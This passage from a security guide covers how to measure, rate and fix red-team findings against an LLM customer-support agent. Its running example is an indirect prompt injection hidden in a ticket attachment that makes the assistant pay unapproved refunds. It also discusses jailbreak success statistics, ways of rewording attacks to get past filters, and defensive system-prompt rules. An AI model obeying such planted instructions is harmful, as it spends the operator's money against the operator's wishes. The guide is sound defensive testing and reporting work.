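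The harmless control needs as much care as the attack. The testers should use the same receipt, ticket text and account, and remove only the hidden instructions. They should alternate between the two files so that an unannounced update affects both sets of runs. OWASP's related rule for agents is to confirm that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them.

The testers' 50 control runs produced no refunds. If the hidden text had made no difference, the chance that all six refunds would fall in the attack runs would be about 1.3%. This is good evidence that the hidden text caused at least some of the refunds.

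Testers need to keep the individual records as well as the totals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems with success rates are often impossible to correct later unless somebody logged the experiment in great detail, so they had to run new ones. The full records contain a working attack and customer-like data, so testers will need to mask both in the copy for general readers.

### What six refunds in 50 runs can show

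The best single estimate of the success rate is 6 divided by 50, or 12%. By chance, the same assistant could easily have produced four refunds or nine. The report should therefore give a range, and the Wilson interval is a good choice for small counts:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = [z ÷ (1 + z²/n)] × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.12), *n* is the number of runs (50), and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The centre is 14.7% and the half-width is 9.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 5.6% to 23.8%.

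The interval contains every true rate for which 6 successes in 50 would be an unsurprising result. If many teams repeated the exercise, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for a different attachment or a new version of the model.

Many introductory courses teach a simpler interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 3.0% to 21.0% for F-03. Unlike the Wilson interval, it gives 0% to 0% when all 50 attempts fail, as if the attack could never work.

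Quadrupling the number of runs only about halves the width of the interval. If the testers had seen 24 refunds in 200 runs, the rate would still be 12% and the interval would be 8.2% to 17.2%.

#### Repeated attempts

An attacker can open more than one ticket. The formula for pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the attempts are independent, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For F-03, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%. Because *p* is uncertain, the testers should also put the ends of its Wilson interval into the formula, which gives a range of 44% to 93%.

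An engineer can use the same formula to decide how many replays to run. At a 12% success rate, it takes 24 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refund. If the true rate is only 5.6%, it takes 52. The report could print both numbers beside the steps, so that nobody closes F-03 because a shorter run produced no refund.

The formula works for one attack on one configuration. It can give badly wrong answers for an average over several attacks, such as the agent hijacking results from the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI). The five malicious tasks in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

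The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and rose to only 80% with 25 attempts. If each independent attempt had a 57% chance of success for every attack, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once. This suggests that some attacks worked easily while others hardly ever worked, even when repeated. Extrapolating from the 57% average therefore overstates what repeated attempts can achieve.

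Real attackers may not get independent attempts either. The retailer's staff might block an account after its second odd refund. The 72% is a fair estimate if nobody notices the attacker.

#### When nothing succeeds

The 50 control runs without a refund don't prove that the assistant never refunds a genuine receipt by mistake. The upper limit on the rate comes from asking how high it could be before 50 failures in a row became implausible:

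upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate is *p*, all *n* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the formula. For 50 runs, the limit is 5.8%. This is a one-sided 95% bound because the rate can't be below zero. Dividing 3 by the number of runs is an easier calculation and gives nearly the same answer, 6%.

The limit is most useful for attacks that failed. If every run fails, the upper limit on the true success rate is 26% after ten runs and 63% after three. If an appendix records only "attack unsuccessful", the reader can't tell how many runs were made. An entry such as "No successes in 50 runs, upper limit 5.8%" lets the reader judge how strong the evidence is.

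### Measuring the rate on the runs that selected the attack

The testers tried six attack texts in attachments before choosing the one in F-03. Suppose that each text had a true success rate of 12%, and that the testers ran each one ten times and kept the best. Luck would raise the observed rate of the chosen text to about 26% on average, more than twice its true rate. Half the time, the chosen text would produce at least three refunds in its ten runs.

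Testers can correct for this by choosing the attack first and then starting the count from zero. The 50 runs in F-03 exclude the earlier trials. The report should still include the number of candidates, which was six, because this shows how hard the testers had to look.

CAISI's researchers guarded against a similar error when they wrote new attacks with the UK AI Security Institute. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in one simulated workplace and measured them on tasks they had set aside, so the 81% success rate of their best attack can't come just from tailoring it to the development tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings (travel, banking and the messaging app Slack).

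The competition suggests that a single success can be unreliable evidence. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded at least once, testing each on every model, including the one it had originally succeeded against. Many failed on that same model. The rerun success rate for the Claude and GPT models was 50% or more, so up to half of those reruns may have failed. Competitors could try an attack several times and submit it for judging once they saw a response they liked, so some of the original successes were probably lucky.

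A report based only on those submissions would have shown a 100% success rate for every attack. This supports RockCyber's distrust of screenshots, but an attack that failed on rerun may still be a real finding. An attack that works one time in eight will fail most reruns and still cost the retailer money.

### Treating related runs as independent

All the formulas above assume that runs are independent. Fifty requests in a single conversation are not, because the model's earlier refusals stay in its context and may lead it to keep refusing. Cached replies and repeated seeds cause the same problem. Fifty tickets opened within a minute could also be affected by the same temporary fault in the retailer's filters.

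The loss of information can be large. Suppose the testers had worked in five sessions of ten runs, and runs in the same session tended to agree. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here *m* is the number of runs per session and *r* measures how closely runs in the same session agree, from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for identical ones. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 50 runs carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval for F-03 would widen to roughly 3.5% to 34%.

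The testers won't know *r* with only five sessions, so it's easier to prevent the problem by starting a new conversation for every run, changing the seed if there is one, and spreading the runs over several days and times. They can then compare the sessions. Six refunds scattered across four days fit the assumption fairly well. If all six had come on the Saturday, something about the system may have changed, and a single rate of 12% would be too low for that day and too high for the others.

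Running 50 variations of an attack is also different from running the same attack 50 times. If the testers change the wording each time, they learn how often attacks of that kind succeed, which may be worth knowing. But an engineer can't use that figure to predict how often one particular attachment will work.

### Grader error

Testers can tell from the payment records whether a run of F-03 succeeded, but other findings depend on judgement. If the assistant invents a returns policy, for example, they might use a second language model to read hundreds of replies and flag the false ones.

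That grader will make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of failures that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and flags 20% of runs. The estimated true success rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.15 ÷ 0.85, which is about 17.6%. In 1,000 runs with 176 real successes, the grader would correctly flag about 159 successes and wrongly flag about 41 of the 824 failures, for a total of 200 flags.

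False alarms matter most when the attack seldom works. This grader would flag 5% of runs even if the assistant never invented a policy, so a reported success rate of 5% could consist entirely of false alarms.

People have to label a sample of replies by hand to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and that sample adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the limited number of test runs. If the 20% comes from 50 runs, and the grader was checked against 100 real successes and 100 failures, the interval for the true rate is about 5% to 33%. The interval for the uncorrected 20% would be 11% to 33%, so ignoring the grader's mistakes makes the evidence look more precise than it is.

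More test runs can't remove this uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with unlimited runs and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, people still had to label about 200 replies to get an interval narrower than ten points. For a finding with 50 runs, having a person read all 50 would take less work.

A further weakness is that the correction relies on the grader's verdict depending only on whether an answer is right. Lee and colleagues show that, under this condition, the correction stays valid when the mix of right and wrong answers changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests whether the condition holds when the same grader marks different models. It uses sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. The correction divides by this value, so a small value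 magnifies every error.

On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, and the uncertainty range for the lower score included zero. On maths questions, the same grader did better on both models, scoring 0.52 and 0.40. When Fiedler applied one shared correction to both models' biology results, the weaker model was wrongly ranked above the stronger one with high confidence. In simulations with a large enough gap between models, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

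These were exam questions, and a grader that checks for invented returns policies may be more consistent. But the retailer's provider can replace the model at any time, and the new model's mistakes may be worded in ways that the grader misses. The testers should label a fresh sample whenever the model changes, including before a retest.

Overall accuracy isn't a safe substitute for these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which 50% of attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the grader catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured success rate averages 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate averages 60%. A retailer choosing between the systems would see a 14-point difference even though their true rates are equal.

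### Comparing rates across studies

Readers will want to know whether 12% is high. They may look for published success rates, and most of those measure something else.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported that their own jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. For each harmful request, the new method sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising of the 392. The established method generated one reply per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the 89% success rate can't show that the new method is better.

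They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in another published study had scored 88% on that model, although the two studies used different graders. Much of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts rather than its design.

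CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models. If a single success were the only standard, all the models would look equally vulnerable, but their attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models are now old, so the range is little evidence of how vulnerable the models the retailer could rent today would be.

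The rates also depend on which attempts the organisers counted and how they defined success. They divided successes by all 271,588 attempts, which gives about 3%. Dividing by the 67,634 attempts that competitors submitted for judging would give about 13%. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those also met the conditions on the final reply, such as hiding the attack. The retailer loses 200 dollars whether or not the reply meets those conditions, so the 16% rate would be the relevant one for F-03.

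When the organisers reran their collection of successful attacks, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45%. The model was unchanged, so the difference from the earlier rate came from removing the weak attacks.

The organisers also removed duplicate attacks on the same model and scenario. Their 8.5% is therefore roughly the share of distinct attack texts, many of them poor, that worked. The 12% in F-03 is how often one chosen attachment worked when the testers repeated it exactly. Comparing the two rates would suggest that the retailer's assistant is weaker than the weakest model in the competition, which neither set of runs supports.

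## Impact and severity: how to rate a finding

The attachment in F-03 works about 12% of the time, but an executive can't tell from that figure whether to switch off refunds today or wait for next month's release. To decide, the executive needs a severity rating, and reports often combine three facts into that one rating: what the attacker made the system do, how much that harms the organisation, and how likely it is to happen.

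In F-03, the system issued a refund without approval. Each such refund can lose the company up to 200 dollars and takes up staff time. The company may also lose the trust of a brand that sells through the site. The likelihood depends on how many customers would try the attack and how often it works.

Rating a finding takes knowledge from different people. The testers saw the 200-dollar refund in the payment records, but they can only guess how much fraud the retailer already absorbs. The finance team knows that figure but not how hard the attack is. If the report rates the finding only as "High", an executive who considers 200 dollars trivial may dismiss it without noticing that anyone with an account can repeat the attack.

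### From attacker to consequence

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's red team breaks each attack into five parts: the system under test; the actor the testers imitate; the tactics, techniques and procedures; the weakness that makes the attack possible; and the impact. Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, techniques are the methods, and procedures are the steps that reproduce the attack.

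Their example is an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer (the actor) sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant display a malicious link. The weakness is that the model has difficulty telling instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware if the user clicks it.

F-03 has a similar chain:

| Element | F-03 |
|---|---|
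| Actor | A dishonest customer with an ordinary account |
| System | The support assistant and its refund tool, on the live website |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection through a ticket attachment |
| Procedure | Open a ticket, upload the file and wait for the refund |
| Weaknesses | The model follows instructions in the attachment, and the payment code accepts its request without approval |
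| Effect on the system | The payment system records an unapproved refund of up to 200 dollars |
| Consequence for the retailer | Lost money, staff time spent tracing refunds, and possibly a brand's business |

Microsoft's "impact" covers everything from extra privileges inside a system to a person losing money in a scam. The last two rows split it into what the testers observed and what the retailer has to estimate.

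The actor doesn't have to be hostile. If an honest customer's receipt happened to contain text that triggered a refund, the weaknesses and the effect would be the same, but the likelihood would be very different.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from possible impacts and working backwards to the attacks that could cause them. Testers who start from the impact "money leaves without approval" would look for every route to the refund tool, including the care guides that nobody had time to test (F-08).

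### OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology

OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology treats risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. The tester scores eight likelihood factors, four technical impact factors and four business impact factors, each from 0 to 9. The average for each group is Low below 3, Medium from 3 to below 6, and High from 6 upwards. A grid then combines likelihood and impact into an overall severity.

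A tester might score F-03 like this:

| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: the attacker | Skill 3, motive 9, opportunity 7, size of group 6 | 6.75 over all eight likelihood factors (High) |
| Likelihood: the weakness | Ease of discovery 7, ease of exploit 5, awareness 9, detection 8 | Included above |
| Technical impact | Confidentiality 0, integrity 3, availability 0, accountability 7 | 2.5 (Low) |
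| Business impact | Financial 3, reputation 4, non-compliance 0, privacy 0 | 1.75 (Low) |

Awareness scores 9 because prompt injection is public knowledge. Detection scores 8 because the retailer logs refunds but nobody reviews them. A financial score of 3 means a minor effect on annual profit.

When testers have good information about business impact, OWASP tells them to use it instead of technical impact. F-03 has High likelihood and Low impact, so its overall severity is Medium.

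That result depends on the zeros in the table, which are an adaptation because the published options include no score for a harm that doesn't occur. The lowest option for privacy is 3, for one person's data, and the lowest for non-compliance is 2, for a minor violation. A tester who used the lowest listed options instead of zeros would get a business impact of exactly 3.0, which is Medium, and F-03 would become High.

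Averaging also hides harm that is severe in only one respect. A flaw that could bankrupt the retailer without affecting its reputation, legal compliance or customers' privacy would score 9, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 2.25, which is rated Low.

To avoid this, OWASP lets an organisation give more weight to the factors that matter most to it, or lets testers skip the averages and identify the factors that drive the result. For F-03, the main factors are that any customer can try the attack and that it costs the organisation money. High likelihood and Medium financial impact give an overall severity of High.

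The methodology's introduction refers readers to alternatives it describes as more mature or better established, such as NIST's guide to risk assessments, SP 800-30. But the methodology is one of the few that include the retailer's finances in the rating.

### CVSS version 4.0

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures the technical severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a nonprofit association of security response teams, maintains it. A tester chooses a value for each of 11 base metrics. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* divides these into five on how an attack works and six on its impact. The impact metrics cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack affects.

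| Metric | Value for F-03 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | The customer uploads the file over the internet |
| Attack Complexity | Low | The same file works without tailoring |
| Attack Requirements | None | The attack needs no unusual setup |
| Privileges Required | Low | The attacker needs a customer account |
| User Interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Integrity of the vulnerable system | Low | The attacker can create false refunds, but only up to 200 dollars each |
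| Other five impact metrics | None | The attack exposes no data and stops no service |

The base score is 5.3 (Medium). CVSS 3.1 calculated the score from a formula, using a number for each metric value. CVSS 4.0 sorts combinations of metric values into groups, looks up the group's score and adjusts it for differences within the group. Changing one metric can therefore change the score by a large amount.

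Attack Requirements is the hardest metric to set for a language model. The tester should set it to "Present" when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, so the attack may need several attempts. F-03 fits that description fairly well, and setting the metric to "Present" would lower its score from 5.3 to 2.3, which is Low. If the tester instead left Attack Requirements unchanged and rated the integrity impact of the false refunds as High, the score would rise to 7.1, which is High.

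Testers also need to say which kind of CVSS score they are reporting. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, a base score assumes the worst case for threats and for the user's own environment. For F-03, this means assuming that criminals already use the attack, but the testers know only that their demonstration works. Entering "proof of concept" would reduce the score to 2.1.

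*CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), notes that the new version dropped the report confidence metric. Testers could have used that metric to show that a finding rested on two runs that may have succeeded by chance. In version 4.0, they have to explain that doubt in the text.

### AIVSS version 0.8

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it to reflect what an agent can do. Version 0.8 is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Its formula differs from version 0.5's, so a report should state which version the testers used.

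An agent's abilities can multiply the harm from a technical flaw. In OWASP's example, a database flaw in a passive reporting tool would be worse in an agent that could read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor.

The calculation has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

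The factor sum adds up the scores for ten characteristics of the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 for a flaw that attackers already exploit, 0.97 for one with a working demonstration and 0.50 for a theoretical one. The mitigation factor is 1.00 with weak or no defences, 0.83 with partial defences and 0.67 with strong ones.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | The assistant issues refunds on the live site without approval |
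| Tools | 0.5 | It can pay out money, but only up to 200 dollars at a time |
| Language | 1.0 | Text in a ticket can lead directly to a tool call |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses the ticket, the order and help articles, but little else |
| Non-determinism | 1.0 | The same file may bring a refund or a refusal, and no later check intervenes |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show the tool calls but not why the model made them |
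| Persistence | 0.5 | It remembers a conversation only while the ticket is open |
| Identity | 0.0 | It always uses the same service account |
| Multiple agents | 0.0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It can't change its own prompt, tools or code |

The sum is 5.0. The uplift is (10 − 5.3) × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 2.3. With no effective defence, the AIVSS score is 7.6, which is High.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank findings but the distance between 5 and 6 need not equal the distance between 9 and 10. Testers should therefore not average them, and should treat two scores in the same severity band as equal. Yet the AIVSS formula itself adds, subtracts and multiplies CVSS scores, which have the same limitation. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, the page for a tool based on the ten factors, says that the tool avoids such arithmetic for this reason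 and sorts findings into bins instead.

The formula also pushes scores towards the top of the scale. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall into all four severity bands. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks, so ordinary findings may spread more widely across the bands. But if a tester kept the same factor scores for every finding on the retailer's assistant, even a trivial flaw with no defence against it would score at least 4.9, or Medium.

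The AIVSS formula can give a higher score to an attack that succeeds less often. OWASP says that the variable behaviour of agents calls for thinking about probability, but the formula has no input for a measured success rate, only a non-determinism factor that raises the score when outputs vary. Taken literally, the formula would give an assistant that obeyed the rigged attachment every time 0 for this factor and an AIVSS score of 7.1. The real assistant, which usually refuses, gets 7.6.

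The 0.67 for strong defences is provisional too. OWASP's contributors agreed on it and plan to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work. The project is also drafting a decision-tree method that testers could use alongside the scores.

### Why the ratings disagree

| Method | Result for F-03 | A defensible change that alters the band |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Risk Rating, with averages | Medium | Using the lowest listed options instead of zeros makes it High |
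| CVSS 4.0 base score | 5.3, Medium | Attack Requirements "Present" makes it 2.3, Low |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 7.6, High | Starting from a CVSS score of 2.3 makes it 6.0, Medium |

CVSS and the Risk Rating Methodology both rate F-03 Medium, but for different reasons. CVSS has no metric for lost money, so it scores F-03 as a small amount of false data. OWASP uses the same CVSS values, which give a score of 5.3, for a software fault that leaves gaps in an agent's logs. The Risk Rating Methodology counts the stolen money but averages it with harms that F-03 doesn't cause, which lowers the score. AIVSS rates F-03 High because the assistant acts without approval, which is also the main reason F-03 is expensive.

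High is the most sensible rating for F-03 because any customer can try the attack, it pays in cash, and nothing in the retailer's payment code prevents a repeat. OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology gives the same rating if the testers base it on the driving factors, meaning those that most affect the result.

The two sides should agree on the method in the rules of engagement, since testers who choose it after seeing the results can get almost any rating they want. The finding should also show the inputs, so that the retailer can correct them:

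> We rate this finding High under the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, using the main factors instead of averages. Any customer can attempt this attack, and the payment code does not stop it. Each success costs up to 200 dollars, and an attacker can repeat it. We estimate a minor effect on annual profit, but the finance team should check this estimate. The CVSS 4.0 base score is 5.3 (network attack, low complexity, no special requirements, customer account needed, no action by anyone else, low integrity impact, no other impact).

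The brackets at the end contain the chosen CVSS values, which testers can also write in a shorthand called a vector. Anyone can enter these values into a CVSS calculator and see how changing one affects the score.

### Disagreement between raters

People who agree on a method may still apply it differently. On OWASP's archived wiki, editors argued about the "skill level" factor in the Risk Rating Methodology. One editor, calling for an end to an edit war, insisted that the factor means the skill of the likely attackers, not the skill the attack requires. Under that reading, expert attackers raise the score, whereas under the other, an attack that a beginner can carry out should raise it. OWASP now refuses proposed changes on the subject.

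Accepting the argument would not change the band for F-03, because replacing the 3 with a 9 only raises the likelihood from 6.75 to 7.5. It could change the band for a finding close to a boundary.

The AIVSS document itself contains a more serious example, in which an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal over a long conversation. OWASP sets User Interaction to "Active" because the attacker has to take part in the dialogue, but that CVSS metric concerns people other than the attacker. If no other person has to act, the correct value is "None", and the CVSS score rises from 2.1 to 6.3. The document uses this case to show how agents can turn a minor flaw into a serious one, but much of the apparent effect comes from the questionable "Active" value.

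These individual cases don't show how often raters disagree, but they are reason enough to have two testers rate each serious finding separately and then compare their inputs. If one chose "None" for Attack Requirements and the other chose "Present", that metric needs an explanation in the report.

### What matters most for an agent

The OWASP AI Exchange has a shorter list of four criteria for deciding which weaknesses in an agent to deal with first: how much the agent can do by itself, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it.

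F-03 is serious on only one of them. The assistant can pay out money without approval, but the effect ends with the ticket and there is no other agent for it to spread to. The retailer may recover some of the money, though that would be difficult if the thief used a false name.

Hidden instructions in a care guide could be worse, because they would stay in the document store until somebody removed them and could affect every customer whose question retrieved that guide. For RAG systems, OWASP tells testers to consider whether a weakness affects one document or a shared source, and whether it crosses a boundary between users. The testers did not try this attack, so F-08 has no severity rating yet, but the possible harm is a reason to test it soon.

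OWASP gives no scale or weights for the four criteria, so testers can't use them to calculate a score, but can use them to check one. Three of the criteria overlap with AIVSS factors, but AIVSS has no factor for irreversibility. A tester who relied on AIVSS alone could give the same score to a refund that the retailer can recover and an email that has already sent customer data to a stranger.

### Using a success rate

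An estimate of the likelihood of a loss should include the attack's success rate, as well as how many people try the attack, how often each one tries and whether anybody stops them.

OWASP treats likelihood as high if attackers can put text directly into the system. For indirect prompt injection, likelihood depends on whether an attacker can discover the route, get access to the data and change it unnoticed. The customer in F-03 supplies the attachment, so getting access is easy. To use a care guide, an attacker would first need to work for a brand or break into its systems.

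For a small loss that an attacker can repeat, the rate gives a useful estimate:

expected loss = number of attempts × success rate × loss per success

A hundred rigged tickets at a 12% success rate would cost the retailer about 2,400 dollars. If an approval check costs 5,000 dollars to add, it would pay for itself after preventing 25 stolen refunds, or about 208 rigged tickets' worth. OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology allows for comparing the cost of a fix with the loss it prevents. In its example, spending 100,000 dollars to prevent 2,000 dollars of fraud a year would take 50 years to pay off. It adds that reputational damage could cost the company much more than the fraud.

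Testers should not multiply the severity score by the success rate, because an attacker can try again after a failed attempt. For F-03, the result would be 5.3 × 0.12, or about 0.6. At the same success rate, a flaw severe enough to give an attacker complete control of a system would drop from 9.3 to about 1.1, so both would be rated Low.

Repetition matters most for the rare but severe outcomes that OWASP warns testers not to dismiss. An attack that extracted the customer database in one of 200 runs has a measured success rate of 0.5%. If that is the true rate, a program making 1,000 independent attempts would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the retailer couldn't get the data back.

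A defence that stops only some wordings of an attack deserves little credit. OWASP says such a defence mostly stops people who are just playing around, because tools for varying an attack are easy to get.

Detection can justify a lower rating. If an attack sets off an alert, OWASP lets testers consider how the owner would respond and how quickly. A retailer that held every refund for a day and had someone check the unusual ones might stop most thefts before any money left. Before lowering the rating, the testers should trigger a refund and see whether anyone cancels it.

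### Harmful replies and jailbreaks

CVSS is less suited to findings about what an assistant says. If a retailer's assistant invents a returns policy, the reply may expose no data, alter no records and interrupt no service. Every impact metric would then be "None" and the CVSS score would be 0, even if the retailer had to honour the policy for a thousand customers.

Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, similarly argues in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* that CVSS still suits many AI security findings but that safety findings need an approach specific to the customer. The Risk Rating Methodology can rate the invented policy better because it has factors for financial and reputational damage, and the retailer can add one for physical injury if the assistant gives advice about heaters.

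*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed rating a jailbreak by its scope, its ease of use and the abilities an attacker gains from it. These measures suit a prompt that unlocks dangerous knowledge in a general-purpose model. They would be a poor guide to the severity of F-03, in which the attacker gains 200 dollars but no new abilities.

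### Labels from the OWASP Top 10

Many reports also label each finding with a category from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) posted the current edition on 3 August and promoted it in an OWASP (2026) announcement on 1 September. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the categories:

- prompt injection
- sensitive information disclosure
- excessive agency
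- supply chain risks, such as a compromised library
- poisoning of data or models
- unbounded consumption, in which heavy use runs up costs or slows the service
- misinformation
- exposure of hidden context, such as a system prompt
- weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which many RAG systems store text
- improper output handling

F-03 needs two of these labels. Prompt injection describes how the attacker gets control, and excessive agency describes why the assistant can then pay out money. If the report uses only prompt injection, the developers may try to make the model harder to trick and leave the payment code unchanged.

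The second label also needs an edition beside it, because excessive agency moved from sixth place to third in the new list, according to *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026).

OWASP (2025) also publishes a Top 10 for agentic applications. F-03 could fall under its "Agent Goal Hijack" or "Tool Misuse & Exploitation". Using both lists is reasonable for an agent, but going from two labels to four or five doesn't make a finding clearer.

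Like the SP 800-53 categories, these labels let the retailer compare one year's findings with the next year's. They also help compliance staff find relevant rules. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and the EU's AI Act. With the right label, the retailer can look up which controls F-03 may breach.

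A category's rank doesn't indicate how severe a particular finding is. Prompt injection is first on the list despite relatively few recorded incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). The ranking describes the field as a whole, and the retailer's assistant may be safer or more exposed than most.

*Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (OWASP, 2017) explains that the ratings in OWASP's older list for web applications leave out the likely attackers, the details of the application and the effect on the business, and that the list's purpose is "not to do this risk analysis for you". *Top 10-2017 Details About Risk Factors* (OWASP, 2017) adds that even a severe weakness may pose little risk if nobody can attack it or if the business has little to lose.

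Experts don't separate the categories very sharply either. In December 2025, the AIVSS project surveyed its contributors about the severity of ten risks to agents. OWASP reports that the average scores covered only 31% of the available range. Most of the difference between two findings must therefore come from the systems they affect. For example, prompt injection is a much smaller problem in WhatsApp's summariser than in an assistant that can pay refunds.

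## Remediation and retesting: what counts as fixed

Suppose the retailer's developers respond to F-03 by adding a line to the system prompt that tells the assistant to ignore instructions in attachments. An engineer uploads the original file three times, gets no refund and wants to close the finding.

Under the WSTG, the engineer could probably call the finding fixed, because OWASP asks for detailed steps to fix each finding but sets no standard for when it is fixed. NIST SP 800-115 says each recommendation should reflect the root cause, so the new line wouldn't be enough if the cause were somewhere else. It also calls for a plan of action and milestones (POA&M) to track the work. The guidance written for AI calls for the attack to succeed less often over repeated runs. In the draft manual that NeuralTrust describes, the attack also becomes a regression test, which developers rerun whenever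 they change the software.

Three failed uploads don't meet that last standard, because an attack that works 12% of the time has a 68% chance of failing three times in a row even without a fix.

### The cause of F-03

Before it pays, the refund service checks only that the request comes from the assistant's account and that the amount is no more than 200 dollars. It does not check whether the customer is entitled to the money.

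A gap like this can appear without anyone making an obvious mistake. The developers may have written the service for support staff, who looked up each order before issuing a refund, so it was reasonable to trust their accounts. When the developers gave the assistant a similar account, nobody wrote down that the software now had to check the order. In NIST's list of root causes, this is poor integration of security into development.

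Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has more authority than the person making the request, who tricks it into using that authority. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, because developers can fix conventional confused deputies but can't reliably stop a model from being fooled. He passes on a design rule that while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A customer may request a refund but not grant one, so an assistant reading a customer's attachment should have the same limit.

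### Four possible fixes

| Fix | What it stops | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded system prompt | Some wordings of the attack | An hour's work | Other wordings, because the refund service still pays whatever the model requests |
| Input filter | Known phrases and familiar ways of hiding text | A subscription or some development, and some genuine receipts blocked | New wordings and plausible lies |
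| Server-side authorisation | Any refund that the retailer's records don't support | A few weeks of development, and delays when the records can't settle a claim | Errors in the records, and harm through replies or other tools |
| Human approval of every refund | Refunds that an attentive employee would reject | Staff time and slower refunds | Tired or misled employees |

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) shows how fragile a prompt can be as a defence. The researchers gave a simulated agent a secret and a policy against disclosing it, then tried to extract the secret through a web page. Their more effective attacks worked 31.9% of the time. A broader policy that forbade disclosure "in any form" reduced this to zero, but one that named specific behaviours without that catch-all phrase raised it to 48.8%. The model was old, so the figures may not apply to the retailer's model, but the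 retailer's developers could easily write the weaker kind of prompt without realising it.

Filters have a similar weakness. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested two filters on pairs of emails that differed by one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to act. The filters distinguished the two versions little better than chance.

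Their travel refund example resembles F-03. An email asks for the refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Inspecting the email for suspicious instructions can't show whether that is true, but software can check the company's own records for the approval.

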